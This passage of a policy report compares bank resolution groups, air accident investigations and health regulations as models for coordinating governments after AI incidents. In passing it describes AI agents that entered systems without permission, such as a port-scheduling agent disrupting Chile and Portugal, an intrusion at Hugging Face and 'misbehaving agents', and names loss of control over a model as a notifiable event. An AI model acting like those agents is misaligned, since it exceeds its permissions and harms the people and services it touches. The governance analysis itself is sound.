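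The New York Fed also wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades from when the deal was signed until it was completed. Without a guarantee, Lehman's trading partners would lose money if the deal fell through, so they would probably stop doing business with Lehman at once. JPMorgan Chase had given such a guarantee in March, when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns, without needing a shareholder vote, as Naked Capitalism's *John Cassidy’s Shot at Bernanke’s Lehman Testimony Goes Wide of the Mark* (2010) points out.

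Under British rules for listed companies, Barclays needed its shareholders' consent to make the promise that would have kept Lehman alive until the purchase was complete. "Clearly we can't get that by tomorrow evening," its chief executive, John Varley, wrote to a colleague late on Saturday, in an email headed "Long island", apparently a code name for Lehman (Varley, 2008, *Long island*). He and his board could agree to buy Lehman, but they had no authority to make that promise themselves.

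Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) could waive the vote. On Sunday Geithner and Christopher Cox, the chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), each telephoned the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, to ask for a waiver, according to Channel 4 News' *Did US authorities try to palm off Lehman’s to Britain?*. McCarthy told Cox there was no precedent for one. As a further reason, the FSA later told Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, that Barclays was so central to British banking that heavy losses there could have endangered the whole system (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). The Bank of England also thought Barclays was taking on too much, according to the Taipei Times (2009).

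The shareholder vote was a real legal obstacle, but the British authorities had little wish to remove it. A waiver might not have saved the deal anyway. *September 2008*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes the British finance minister, Alistair Darling, admitting two years later that he had vetoed the deal. He feared that British taxpayers would end up paying for an American bank's losses. The FSA also maintained that Barclays did not really want to give the guarantee.

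McCarthy wanted the New York Fed to give the guarantee instead. Baxter testified that the New York Fed had no authority to do so, because it could lend only against collateral and Lehman had far too little to cover an unlimited guarantee. Congress gave the Treasury the power to issue guarantees in October, after Lehman had failed.

### What each side had assumed

Baxter said the New York Fed learned only on Sunday that Barclays could not deliver the guarantee. He told the inquiry commission that he was "stunned", because Barclays knew what JPMorgan had done in March. American officials seem to have assumed that if they found a willing buyer and paid for the bad assets, the British authorities would agree to the rest of the deal.

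They had some warning that it might not. Valukas found that on 10 September the New York Fed's staff drew up a plan for the weekend that listed shareholder approval and the consent of foreign regulators among the issues to settle before the bankers met. On Friday Darling told Paulson that a deal would be impossible if it exposed Barclays to too much risk. On Saturday evening McCarthy told Geithner that the proposal would raise significant issues, but that he could not judge it because Barclays had not yet shown it to him.

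The British Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA all expected the US government to provide a financial guarantee, according to a Guardian report quoted in Mother Jones' *Who Let Lehman Fail* (2009). Paulson had told the Wall Street bankers that the government would not contribute any money, but this was partly a tactic to make them pay. Geithner later said the government would have lent money to help a willing buyer. By the FSA's account, Paulson also told Darling that the New York Fed might give Barclays "regulatory assistance", so officials in London had reason to think the American refusal was less firm than it sounded. The deal failed before anyone signed it, so it was not quite what Putnam calls involuntary defection.

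On Sunday 14 September, officials asked Lehman's representatives whether they would file for bankruptcy that night. Their lawyer replied that nobody in the room had the authority and that the board would have to vote, according to the FCIC. Lehman's parent company filed on Monday. The New York Fed kept lending to Lehman's American brokerage so that it could wind down gradually. Baxter assumed that the Bank of England could do the same for the London brokerage, but he did not know that it got all its cash from the parent in New York. The London brokerage went straight into insolvency proceedings.

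### The Fortis rescue

Two weeks later, three governments did agree on a rescue. Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer with a large business in Luxembourg. It had overstretched itself by buying part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and by late September customers were withdrawing their money. On 29 September the governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg announced they would put in €11.2 billion. Belgium's share was €4.7 billion, according to *Belgium* (2024), a case study of the rescue. Luxembourg's was €2.5 billion, according to Delano's *2008, the rescue of Fortis and Dexia*, which leaves €4 billion for the Netherlands. Each government was to own 49 per cent of the Fortis business in its own country, East & Partners' *Fortis saved by Benelux nations* (2008) reported, so the bank would be easy to divide later.

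Customers and lenders kept withdrawing money. On 3 October, four days after the joint announcement, the Dutch government said it would buy the Dutch businesses outright. Belgium then took almost full ownership of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75 per cent of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. The Dutch and Belgian supervisors had worked together for years and exchanged information, but they disagreed about what the information meant and how urgent the situation was, according to the Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). The committee brings together bank supervisors from many countries.

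None of the governments had obtained the consent of Fortis's shareholders. On 12 December a Brussels appeal court suspended the sale to BNP Paribas and ruled that this sale and the earlier ones to the Dutch and Belgian states needed a shareholder vote to be valid under Belgian law. The shareholders first voted no, and approved the Belgian and French parts only after renegotiation. The sale to BNP Paribas went through on 12 May 2009, more than seven months after the first rescue. At the time, neither Belgian nor Dutch law gave financial authorities an effective way to override shareholders in an emergency.

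Belgium and Luxembourg handled another bank, Dexia, better in the same weeks. On 9 October they and France agreed to guarantee its borrowing, with Belgium covering 60.5 per cent, France 36.5 per cent and Luxembourg 3 per cent. These shares roughly matched the large stakes that investors and public bodies from the three countries already owned in Dexia. The rescuers of Fortis had no such ready basis for dividing the cost.

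Some countries were too small for their promises to be worth much. On 8 October 2008, Iceland's financial supervisor told its German counterpart that the bank Kaupthing would send its German branch enough money to cover all deposits. The next day the supervisor took control of Kaupthing, and Germany froze the branch.

### A crisis management group for each bank

In April 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published principles for handling cross-border bank crises. Under these principles, the relevant authorities were to meet regularly about particular banks and discuss what would stop them from acting together if one got into severe trouble. In 2011 the G20 governments endorsed a fuller standard, the Key Attributes.

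The first is legal power. The standard expects each country to give an authority the power to deal with a failing bank without asking its shareholders, its creditors or the bank itself, a process called resolution. One of the main tools is the "bail-in", in which the authority cancels the old shares and turns bonds into new shares. The bondholders become the owners, and the bank has fresh capital without taxpayers' money. With such a law in 2008, Belgium's government might not have needed a shareholder vote.

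The second part is a crisis management group for each bank whose failure could destabilize the global financial system. Its members are public bodies from the bank's home country and from host countries where the bank has operations that matter to its resolution. The text of the standard, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Crisis Management Groups (CMGs)* (2024), lists supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and the bodies responsible for guarantee schemes as members, but not the bank itself. The group signs a cooperation agreement that sets out each member's role and how members share information. It also helps prepare a resolution plan. In many plans, the home authority acts on the parent company alone so that the foreign subsidiaries can stay open.

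The agreements generally aren't legally binding. The Basel Committee explained in 2010 that binding ones would be hard to get because each authority answers to its own country's taxpayers and depositors, and is likely to put them first in a crisis. The Committee considered an enforceable deal on sharing losses, but judged broad agreement on one unlikely in the short term. A regulator also usually can't promise public money, since that requires approval from a government or parliament. The members can, however, find out beforehand which consents each of them would need.

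Membership depends on a country's importance to the bank, so it can leave out countries that rely heavily on the bank. A subsidiary that brings in 1 per cent of a global bank's profits may hold a third of a small country's deposits. The FSB (2015) acknowledges that a bank's failure could be systemic for a country outside the group, and that membership involves a trade-off between efficiency and inclusiveness. It asks members to make sure such countries get relevant information, but doesn't give those countries a part in the decisions.

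### Credit Suisse in March 2023

These arrangements had their most serious test at Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank whose customers lost confidence in it in 2022 and withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day in early October. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had already begun intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the FSB's review, describes the preparations in detail.

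FINMA valued the bank twice and discussed the figures with the group. It translated its draft legal orders from German into English so that foreign authorities could prepare to recognise them. The group also agreed on a timetable, and FINMA cut the plan's expected execution time to five days. In November it invited the SEC to join, because American investors held many of the bonds that a bail-in would convert into shares. The SEC could not join until its commissioners had approved the cooperation agreement.

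The final run began on Wednesday 15 March 2023. By Saturday morning the group had near-final documents, and by Sunday FINMA could have carried out the bail-in. Credit Suisse would then have opened on Monday with capital of about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators require. The foreign authorities involved told the FSB that they had been ready to support the bail-in.

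Switzerland instead arranged for UBS, a larger rival, to buy Credit Suisse. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in new loans, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. An emergency decree removed both banks' shareholders' right to vote on the merger. The need for a shareholder vote had stopped Barclays from buying Lehman, and the Key Attributes had not solved this problem because they don't give any authority power over the buyer's shareholders. Switzerland could remove the requirement overnight because both banks were Swiss. If UBS had been British, the Swiss cabinet would have had to ask London for a waiver, as Geithner did.

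### Why Switzerland set the plan aside

Swiss officials feared that imposing losses on bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, would spread panic. They also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse on its own, however much capital it had. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

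American law added further doubt because turning the bonds into shares counted as a sale of securities, which the bank had to register with the SEC unless an exemption applied. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance. Although it was a member of the group, it had no power to give the assurance the group most needed from it, and Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion. FINMA thought it had found a lawful way to convert the bonds, but the SEC's staff told the FSB that a bail-in would have faced legal challenges.

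It is hard to tell whether the Swiss fears were justified. Investors interviewed that July said the market had expected a bail-in, and most people consulted by a Swiss expert group thought the danger of a global crisis was much smaller than Swiss officials did, though none of them had to make the decision that Sunday. The FSB concluded that its framework was sound, since Switzerland had a workable alternative. But the FSB was assessing its own framework, and nobody has yet carried out such a plan for a bank of this kind.

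The preparations did help with the merger. The Swiss authorities had spent months designing an emergency loan scheme for use in a resolution, so the government could introduce it in one weekend. FINMA has said that it was ready to carry out the bail-in if the talks with UBS had not produced a deal in time, and having that alternative may also have made the negotiations easier. FINMA had told the foreign members that a merger was an option, but they had no way to insist on the plan they had helped to write.

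Authorities outside the group were less well prepared. FINMA did contact supervisors in the Asia-Pacific region before the announcement, which was important because their markets open first on a Monday. But the rescue wiped out 16 billion francs of a type of bond that many other banks had issued, while Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares. Holders of similar bonds elsewhere became alarmed, and authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union had to reassure them publicly. The FSB's review advised home authorities to inform more of their foreign counterparts, including those in countries that would be affected only indirectly. In January 2026 the FSB added a note on communicating with host authorities outside the groups to its *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups (Revised Version)* (2026).

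### One standing group for each AI developer

Governments could set up a group for each large AI developer, similar to those for large banks. OpenAI's might include the US Commerce Department, with its testing centre CAISI, as the home authority, and the European Commission's AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator as host authorities. Several parts of the banking model would carry over, some more easily than others.

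| In banking | For an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Home and host authorities meet regularly about one bank | The same, for one developer | The United States would be the home authority for most of the leading developers outside China |
| A written cooperation agreement | An agreement on who notifies whom, and how fast | Few; it need not be binding |
| A resolution plan | A plan for halting, isolating and restarting models, with draft orders ready | Nobody has tried it |
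| Regular figures from the bank | Logs, security reports and a list of where the models run | No general US law compels developers to supply them |
| Bonds that absorb losses | Insurance or a compensation fund | Someone has to pay for it |
| Legal power to take control of the bank | None at present | It would need new legislation |

Such a group might have helped in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order cut South Korea's cyber-defence agency off from Anthropic's Mythos model. As a member of Anthropic's group, Korea could have expected a call on the Friday and perhaps a chance to argue for a narrower order. It would not have had a veto, just as the foreign members had none over the Swiss decision. In the Medicare case, the group would not have known about the breach during the 29 days that OpenAI kept it to itself, unless a law or agreement had required OpenAI to report it. Bank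 supervisors can demand figures before a crisis, so their groups do not depend on the bank's goodwill.

Chile is a minor market for a Californian developer, so it would probably be left out, as small host countries are in banking. Members could instead choose countries by how much harm the developer's models could do there. That would make the group large, so it might be more practical to give each country outside the group a named member who has to keep it informed.

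The most important power that governments lack over AI developers, compared with banks, is the power to take control of the company. Under the Key Attributes, a resolution authority can run a bank itself or appoint an administrator. It can also dismiss the managers, keep essential services going and transfer the business to another company. The powers that the Commerce Department and the European Commission used against AI developers in 2026 were much narrower, and neither body could appoint an administrator to run the company.

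For most incidents, an order to stop the model would be enough. Government control would matter if the company defied the order, or if it collapsed while hospitals depended on its models. But the administrator would need the company's engineers to run those models, and other governments might be alarmed if Washington took direct control of a model that was good at hacking.

Bank authorities also have more time and better signs of trouble. The authorities in Credit Suisse's group had about nine months to prepare, could track the bank's cash and capital daily, and could act over a weekend while markets were closed. AI developers have no agreed measure that shows when a model has become too dangerous to run, and AI agents can keep running over a weekend. An authority also cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, even if it controls the company that made it.

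## Air accidents and disease outbreaks, where treaties name the participants in advance

Treaties on air accidents and disease outbreaks settle who takes part before anything happens, whereas a foreign authority joins a bank's crisis management group by invitation, and a small country may never get one. After an air accident, a country can join the investigation if it has one of a few set connections to the aircraft or the crash. In public health, every government has to name an office that deals with the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Joining an air accident investigation gives a country far more rights than having a WHO contact office does.

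### Seats in an air accident investigation

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation contains the technical rules on accidents. Its current text is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Under the Annex, investigations have the sole purpose of preventing more accidents and must stay separate from any proceedings about blame or liability.

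The country where the accident happens leads the investigation, though it can delegate all or part of the work to another country. It must notify the other countries concerned as quickly as possible, even if its information is incomplete. If it doesn't know about a serious incident on its territory, the country where the aircraft is registered or the operator is based must tell it. A similar rule for AI would require host governments to notify affected governments.

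A country is also entitled to appoint an accredited representative if the aircraft was registered, designed or manufactured there, or if the operator is based there. The manufacturer can't appoint its own representative, but its government may appoint advisers whom the company proposes, and they work under the representative's supervision. Boeing's engineers can therefore examine a crashed Boeing as advisers to the American representative.

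| Connection to the accident | Who attends | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| It happened in the country | Investigator-in-charge | Control the wreckage, the recorders and the investigation |
| The country registered, operates, designed or manufactured the aircraft | Accredited representative, with advisers | Visit the scene; examine the wreckage; suggest questions for witnesses; see all relevant evidence and get copies of documents; take part in reading the recorders, in tests and in discussions of causes and recommendations; make submissions; comment on the draft report |
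| The country supplied information, facilities or experts on request | Accredited representative, with advisers | The same, but the lead country may limit them to the matters it helped with |
| Its citizens died or suffered serious injuries | An expert | Visit the scene; receive facts approved for public release, news of progress and the final report |
| A company operates or made the aircraft | Advisers, through a government | Take part as far as their representative needs them to |

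Representatives must hand over all the relevant information they have. They may not reveal findings without the investigating country's consent, but they may report to their own governments so that those governments can act on safety problems. Sumwalt (2019), testifying for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Congress that the investigating country controls the release of all information.

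None of the visiting representatives has a veto. The lead country sends them a draft of its final report and normally gives them 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. It must either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if they prefer, append the comments to it.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia just over four months earlier. Both planes had MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that it is too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was wrong on flight 302.

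Ethiopia led the investigation because the Boeing 737 Max crashed there, and it was also the country of registry and the operator's home. The United States took part as the country of design and manufacture. France had none of these connections, but the Ethiopians sent the flight recorders to Paris so that the work would be independent of the American manufacturer, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. A country that supplies facilities on request is entitled to take part, and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, participated throughout.

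The final report came out on 23 December 2022. It gave one probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* lists ten contributory factors from the report, all about the aircraft's design or Boeing's analysis, training and instructions.

The Americans and the French agreed that MCAS had played this part. They objected to what the report left out about the pilots. A stall warning had gone off just after take-off, before MCAS activated. According to the BEA, the crew should have disengaged the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead, the captain repeatedly tried to switch the autopilot on, and the throttle stayed at take-off power. The aircraft eventually flew so fast that the forces on the controls became unmanageable. The BEA wanted the report to explain the crew's behaviour by examining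 their training and experience. It also regretted that the published cockpit transcript omitted passages in which the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience, was struggling.

The NTSB went further and argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. It also faulted the airline for not properly preparing its pilots after the Indonesian crash, when Boeing and the US regulator sent out new instructions.

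The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report attributed the failure to electrical problems that had existed since the aircraft was built. The NTSB (2023) found that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and complained that the report omitted the evidence for this. The BEA also thought it was a bird. It relied on wind tunnel tests and modelling by the sensor's manufacturer, which had presented the results in Addis Ababa in September 2019.

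Ethiopia, the United States and France all had interests to protect. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) answers to the transport ministry, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), and the state owns the airline. Boeing is one of America's largest exporters, and a US regulator had approved the MAX. France is home to Boeing's rival Airbus, so it had less reason to be lenient with Boeing, though a French company helps to make the MAX's engines.

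The American and French case about the sensor seems stronger because it rests on tests, although the company that ran them had an interest in blaming a bird rather than its own product. The positions on the pilots are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The report could have kept the design of MCAS as the main cause and still examined why the two pilots didn't follow the procedures, since naming a cause under Annex 13 doesn't assign fault.

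### A right to comment that nobody could enforce

The NTSB commented on a first draft in 2021. It found that a revised draft did not address those comments properly, so it sent longer ones and asked the Ethiopian bureau to append them if it would not include them in the report. According to the NTSB (2022), the published report contained only a link to an older version of its comments. The BEA (2023) complained that the link to the French comments led to the wrong document. The report also included new material that the Americans had not had a chance to review.

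The rule in force at the time gave the other countries 60 days to comment and already required the lead country to incorporate their comments in its report or append them, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. But ICAO could not force Ethiopia to change its report. The NTSB published its own comments on 27 December, the day it received the final version, and more in January, and the BEA did the same.

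American and French participation in the investigation was quite valuable, though it fell short of what the rules provided for. The two agencies had seen the evidence, which made their public dissent credible, and anyone can now compare the three accounts. But their objections became public only nearly four years after the crash.

### Investigators recommend, and regulators give orders

Airlines and regulators, rather than the investigators, decided whether to ground the MAX, so the dispute did not keep a dangerous aircraft in the air. Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying it at once, and Ethiopia's aviation regulator banned it from the country's airspace four days after the crash. Other countries also grounded it, and it stayed out of service for 20 months. Regulators also decided on its return. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, on the website of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes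 how one regulator decided to draw its own conclusions and set its own conditions. Its review began with MCAS but soon covered the whole flight control system.

Investigators can send safety recommendations to any government at any stage of an investigation. A government that receives one has 90 days to report what it is doing in response, or why it will not act.

This division probably makes it easier for governments to admit foreign representatives, since they can see all the evidence but still can't ground anyone's fleet. The same division could work for AI. In the port case, Chile could disconnect its scheduling system on the first night without asking an investigator for permission. A joint investigation would then give each government facts to help it decide for itself whether to allow the agent back.

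Annex 13 also requires an investigator who suspects sabotage to make sure that the security authorities of the countries concerned are told immediately, but it doesn't require the investigation to stop. By contrast, the IAPS plan for a US-China incident channel would move openly hostile acts to other channels.

### Focal points for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules on how countries report and respond to dangerous outbreaks. Each country must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all times. When national officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require a notice to WHO. For most others, the officials work through four questions:

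- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment, so a slow assessment delays the notification. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it can ask the country about it. The country then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the question. China has made no such commitment for calls to its military hotline.

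WHO's Western Pacific office has tested the focal points in its region almost every year since 2008, and Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) found in *Exercise Crystal* that on average 99 per cent could be contacted by email. The focal points could prepare for this annual exercise, so a message on a holiday weekend might reach fewer of them.

Getting something done after the email arrives is harder. Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, invited the focal points of all 196 countries bound by the Regulations to take part in late 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Representatives of 121 answered, or 62 per cent. Most knew how to notify WHO and thought they had the necessary expertise. The obstacles they reported included:

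- ministries that would not cooperate or were hard to reach;
- poor information technology;
- a lack of authority to report a possible emergency;
- shortcomings in WHO's own guidance.

These are the respondents' own accounts, and the offices that did not reply may have been in better or worse shape. But a focal point that lacks the authority to report can't do its main job, even if it responds quickly. The Australian mailbox that received OpenAI's notice had much the same problem.

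Wilson, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, describe the focal points' purpose as sharing information about disease events with WHO. If an outbreak starts across the border, a focal point may receive whatever WHO passes on, but it has no right to visit the hospital, test samples or comment on draft findings. WHO's director-general decides whether the outbreak is an international emergency, and even then can only recommend measures to governments. An accredited representative in an air accident investigation can't give orders either, but has a right to see the evidence and argue about it.

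The health rules do have one advantage for AI incidents because they work within hours and days. Annex 13 aims for a final report within a year, and the shipping line in the port case would have replaced the agent long before then.

### The National IHR Authority

In June 2024 WHO's member states amended the Regulations. The new text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), adds a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how a country carries out the Regulations. A government can give this role to its existing focal point or to a separate body. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

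The Authority could help with the complaint about other ministries, because it now has the formal task of coordinating them. But its power depends on national law. If a government just gives a unit in its health ministry a new title, that unit still can't make the agriculture ministry report sick poultry.

Changes to the Regulations bind every country that does not object in time. When the World Health Assembly adopted the amendments, it recognised countries' right to reject them or enter reservations. Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform* reports that twelve countries refused, including the United States, Argentina, Italy and New Zealand. The newsletter opposes the reforms, so its count needs some caution. It reports that the earlier rules still apply to all twelve except the United States and Argentina, which left WHO in early 2026.

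New Zealand announced in March 2026 that it was rejecting the amendments, six months after they had taken effect elsewhere. It could still refuse because it had also rejected an earlier change that cut the time for objecting from 18 months to 10. Its foreign minister, Winston Peters, said that decisions about New Zealanders' health should be made in Wellington, not Geneva. One group that lobbied him objected to new domestic authorities, among other things, so even a coordinating office can meet resistance.

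Germany's government supported the amendments but could not bind the country on its own. The constitution required a law approved by both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

### Connections that could earn a seat in an AI incident

No treaty gives a country a seat after an AI incident. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that other high-risk fields decide in advance who convenes the participants and who raises the alarm, while in an AI crisis participants may be having the important conversations for the first time. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans for specified scenarios. The plans would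 show what each participant expects to do, but they would not give Chile a right to see a log held in California, as a seat modelled on Annex 13 could.

Four connections to an incident seem reasonable grounds for joining the talks. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, which in the port case is the shipping line.

| Connection | Closest match in aviation | In the port case | Where the test becomes unclear |
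|---|---|---|---|
| Home of the developer | Country of design or manufacture | United States | Another company has retrained the model, or anyone can download it |
| Location of the servers | None | Ireland | Copies run in several countries, or move during the incident |
| Home of the deployer | Country of the operator | The shipping line's home country | The company is registered in one country and run from another; the developer is testing its own model |
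| Location of the victims | Country where the accident happened | Chile and Portugal | There are dozens of victims, or the harm is indirect |

Drones raise a question similar to the one about servers, because the pilot may be in a different country from the aircraft. Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft, and investigators may examine the remote pilot's station and the data link as evidence. Hosting the pilot's station does not by itself entitle a country to a place in the investigation. The country must qualify in another way, for instance by supplying information on request, as France did with the recorders. A rule that gives countries a place for supplying information would suit Ireland, whose main contribution would be getting the cloud operator's records to the investigators. It would also give the Irish government a reason to help.

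The developer's home country is easiest to use as a test when one company built the model and still runs it, and much harder to use when the model can be downloaded. Suppose the agent in the port case were a Chinese model that a Brazilian firm had retrained and the shipping line had then adjusted. China could explain the original design, but Brazil might know more about the fault. Aviation records list both the aircraft's designer and the company that assembled it, so investigators can tell them apart, but a copied model may come with no records.

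Choosing who leads may be the hardest problem. An air crash normally has one site, but the port agent hits Chile and Portugal on the same night, so both could claim the lead. For a crash outside any country's territory, Annex 13 gives the lead to the country of registry. AI models have no comparable register, and giving the lead to the developer's home country would put the US government in charge of investigating most of the leading American models. Other governments would have the same worry that led Ethiopia to send flight 302's recorders to Paris. Chile and Portugal could agree that one of them leads and the other has full rights of access. If neither had the experts, they could delegate the technical work to an AI safety institute elsewhere and keep responsibility for the report.

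Leading the investigation would also give Chile less control than it gave Ethiopia, which had the wreckage and the recorders in its territory. Chile would have the port's records, but the developer's logs would be in California. Annex 13 requires any country to provide the relevant information available to it when the lead country asks. An AI version would also need to require the developer's home government to obtain the logs from the developer.

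Letting every country with victims participate fully would make an investigation very slow if the incident affected as many organisations as OpenAI's misbehaving agents did. Aviation limits the number of full participants by giving a smaller set of rights to the countries of passengers who were killed or seriously injured. For AI, governments would have to decide how much lost money, stolen data or disruption entitles a country to participate fully, and how much entitles it only to regular information.

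Gomez and colleagues propose one test for deciding which incidents need an international response. Its criteria include whether containing an incident requires countries to work together and whether a near miss has exposed a fault that could recur elsewhere. Of the ten real and adapted incidents they tested, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. They also propose that some AI incidents should always require a notice, as some diseases do: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The notice would not wait for confirmed harm, because the developer may see only the danger while somebody else sees only the damage.

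A crashed airliner also has a registration number on it, so investigators know within hours which governments to call. An AI agent may carry no mark of its origin, as Hugging Face found in July. In the port case, Chile might not know for days whether to call the United States, China or neither. The affected governments would have to start talks without the developer's home country and add it once somebody traced the agent.

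## Matching participants to decisions, with a worked example

An air accident investigation can take a year, so its members have time to argue about the evidence. In an AI incident, many decisions are due within hours, and they stall if nobody on the call can make them. The older crises and the AI cases of 2026 stalled at different points.

| Case | Who had the facts | Who could act | Who could bind others | What was missing | Result |
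|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | OpenAI | OpenAI; Services Australia, on its own site | Nobody could make OpenAI report | A duty to report; an official authorised to alert other agencies | 92 days until the prime minister's office knew |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face, in part each | Both companies | European Commission | Settled law on laboratory tests | The companies ended it; no finding by December |
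| US order against Anthropic | Anthropic and Amazon | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | A say for foreign users | Models offline in a day; South Korea's cyber agency lost access |
| US-China AI channel | Developers | Developers | Each president, for his own state | Staff, a threshold, a US duty to report | A promise of a channel |
| US calls to Beijing | Each side's forces | Each side's forces | Top leaders | Willingness to answer, sometimes permission | Silence for hours or days |
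| Fukushima | TEPCO's plant | The superintendent | Prime minister; industry minister | A company liaison with a clear mandate | TEPCO ordered a stop that no minister had asked for |
| Lehman Brothers | Lehman, Barclays and regulators, in part each | Barclays' board, up to a point | British regulator, by waiving a vote | Shareholders' consent | Bankruptcy |
| Credit Suisse | Swiss regulator and its foreign partners | Swiss authorities | Swiss government | Legal certainty in the US | A merger in place of the prepared plan |
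| Flight 302 | Ethiopian, US and French investigators | Airlines | Aviation regulators | A means to enforce the right to comment | Three rival accounts |
| Disease outbreaks | National health officials | The same officials | Governments | Authority to report, in some offices | Offices that answer email but may struggle to act |

### What recurs and what conflicts

At Fukushima and in the Medicare case, the government depended on one company both for the facts and for the first safe step. In the two banking cases, the obstacle was a consent that somebody could have identified beforehand. The New York Fed's staff did identify one, listing shareholder approval four days before the need for it blocked the Barclays deal. Slow equipment explains very little. In 1967 a hotline message reached Moscow in two minutes, while Moscow once took ten hours to send a message its leaders had already decided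 on.

The cases give mixed evidence on how far to trust the person on the spot. Yoshida was probably right to keep seawater flowing into the reactor, but the night before he had been wrong about which reactor was in more danger. The evidence is also mixed on whether it helps to name an office in advance. The staff of the US and Russian nuclear centres pass on notices without asking anyone, whereas some disease focal points lack the authority to report despite having a treaty behind them. And a mandate is no use if its holder doesn't want to use it. Britain could have waived the Barclays vote, and Jiang Zemin could have taken Clinton's call, but neither did.

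These cases don't show how often a missing mandate causes a failure. They are famous mostly because something went wrong, and an incident that two duty officers settle by telephone leaves few records.

### From decisions to seats

A convener can still use them to draw up a list of participants. The method has five steps:

1. **List the decisions.** Each should be a question that someone can answer with yes or no, with a time by which the answer is useful. "Contain the incident" is too vague, while "suspend this customer's servers by midnight" will do.
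2. **Find who can lawfully make each one.** The answer may be in a statute, a contract or a company's own rules. The convener should also ask whether anyone else has to consent, such as a board or a court.
3. **Seat that person, or someone with their written authority.** The document should state which acts it covers, up to what limit and until when.
4. **Mark everyone else as an adviser or as someone to inform.** An adviser's doubt does not count as a refusal. TEPCO's head office made that mistake when Takekuro reported that the prime minister had not yet decided.
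5. **Name a fallback for each gap.** This can be a second person with the same power, or a safe step that someone else can take in the meantime.

Practitioners have noticed the same problem. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. It warns that unclear authority wastes critical time in a crisis, and that many organisations have never tested their response plans. These points had support at the meeting, but they do not represent a consensus and are not based on measurements.

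### Advance authorisation

If the right person can't be on the call, advance authorisation is the fastest substitute. To be usable, the authorisation must specify the event that activates it, the action it permits, the limits on that action and who must be told afterwards. For example, if an agent enters a system without permission, the duty engineer may halt the agent for that customer for up to 72 hours and must tell the vice-president within one hour.

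The authorisation suits actions that people can undo. Halting an agent costs the developer some sales, but the engineer can switch it back on, whereas once a foreign government has read patient records, nobody can take them back. Halting can still do harm, so if a hospital plans its operations with the model, the authorisation needs an exception or a warning period. An attacker might also fake an alarm to get the model switched off.

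The person with authority has to recognise the danger and feel free to act. OpenAI's on-call staff saw odd traffic in June and advised against stopping the test. TEPCO's plan let Yoshida exceed his normal authority in an emergency, but he kept asking head office. Regular drills would probably help with both problems.

Governments can also give themselves emergency powers in advance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, recommends powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system, with courts and transparency rules to prevent misuse.

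### Provisional commitments and separate tables

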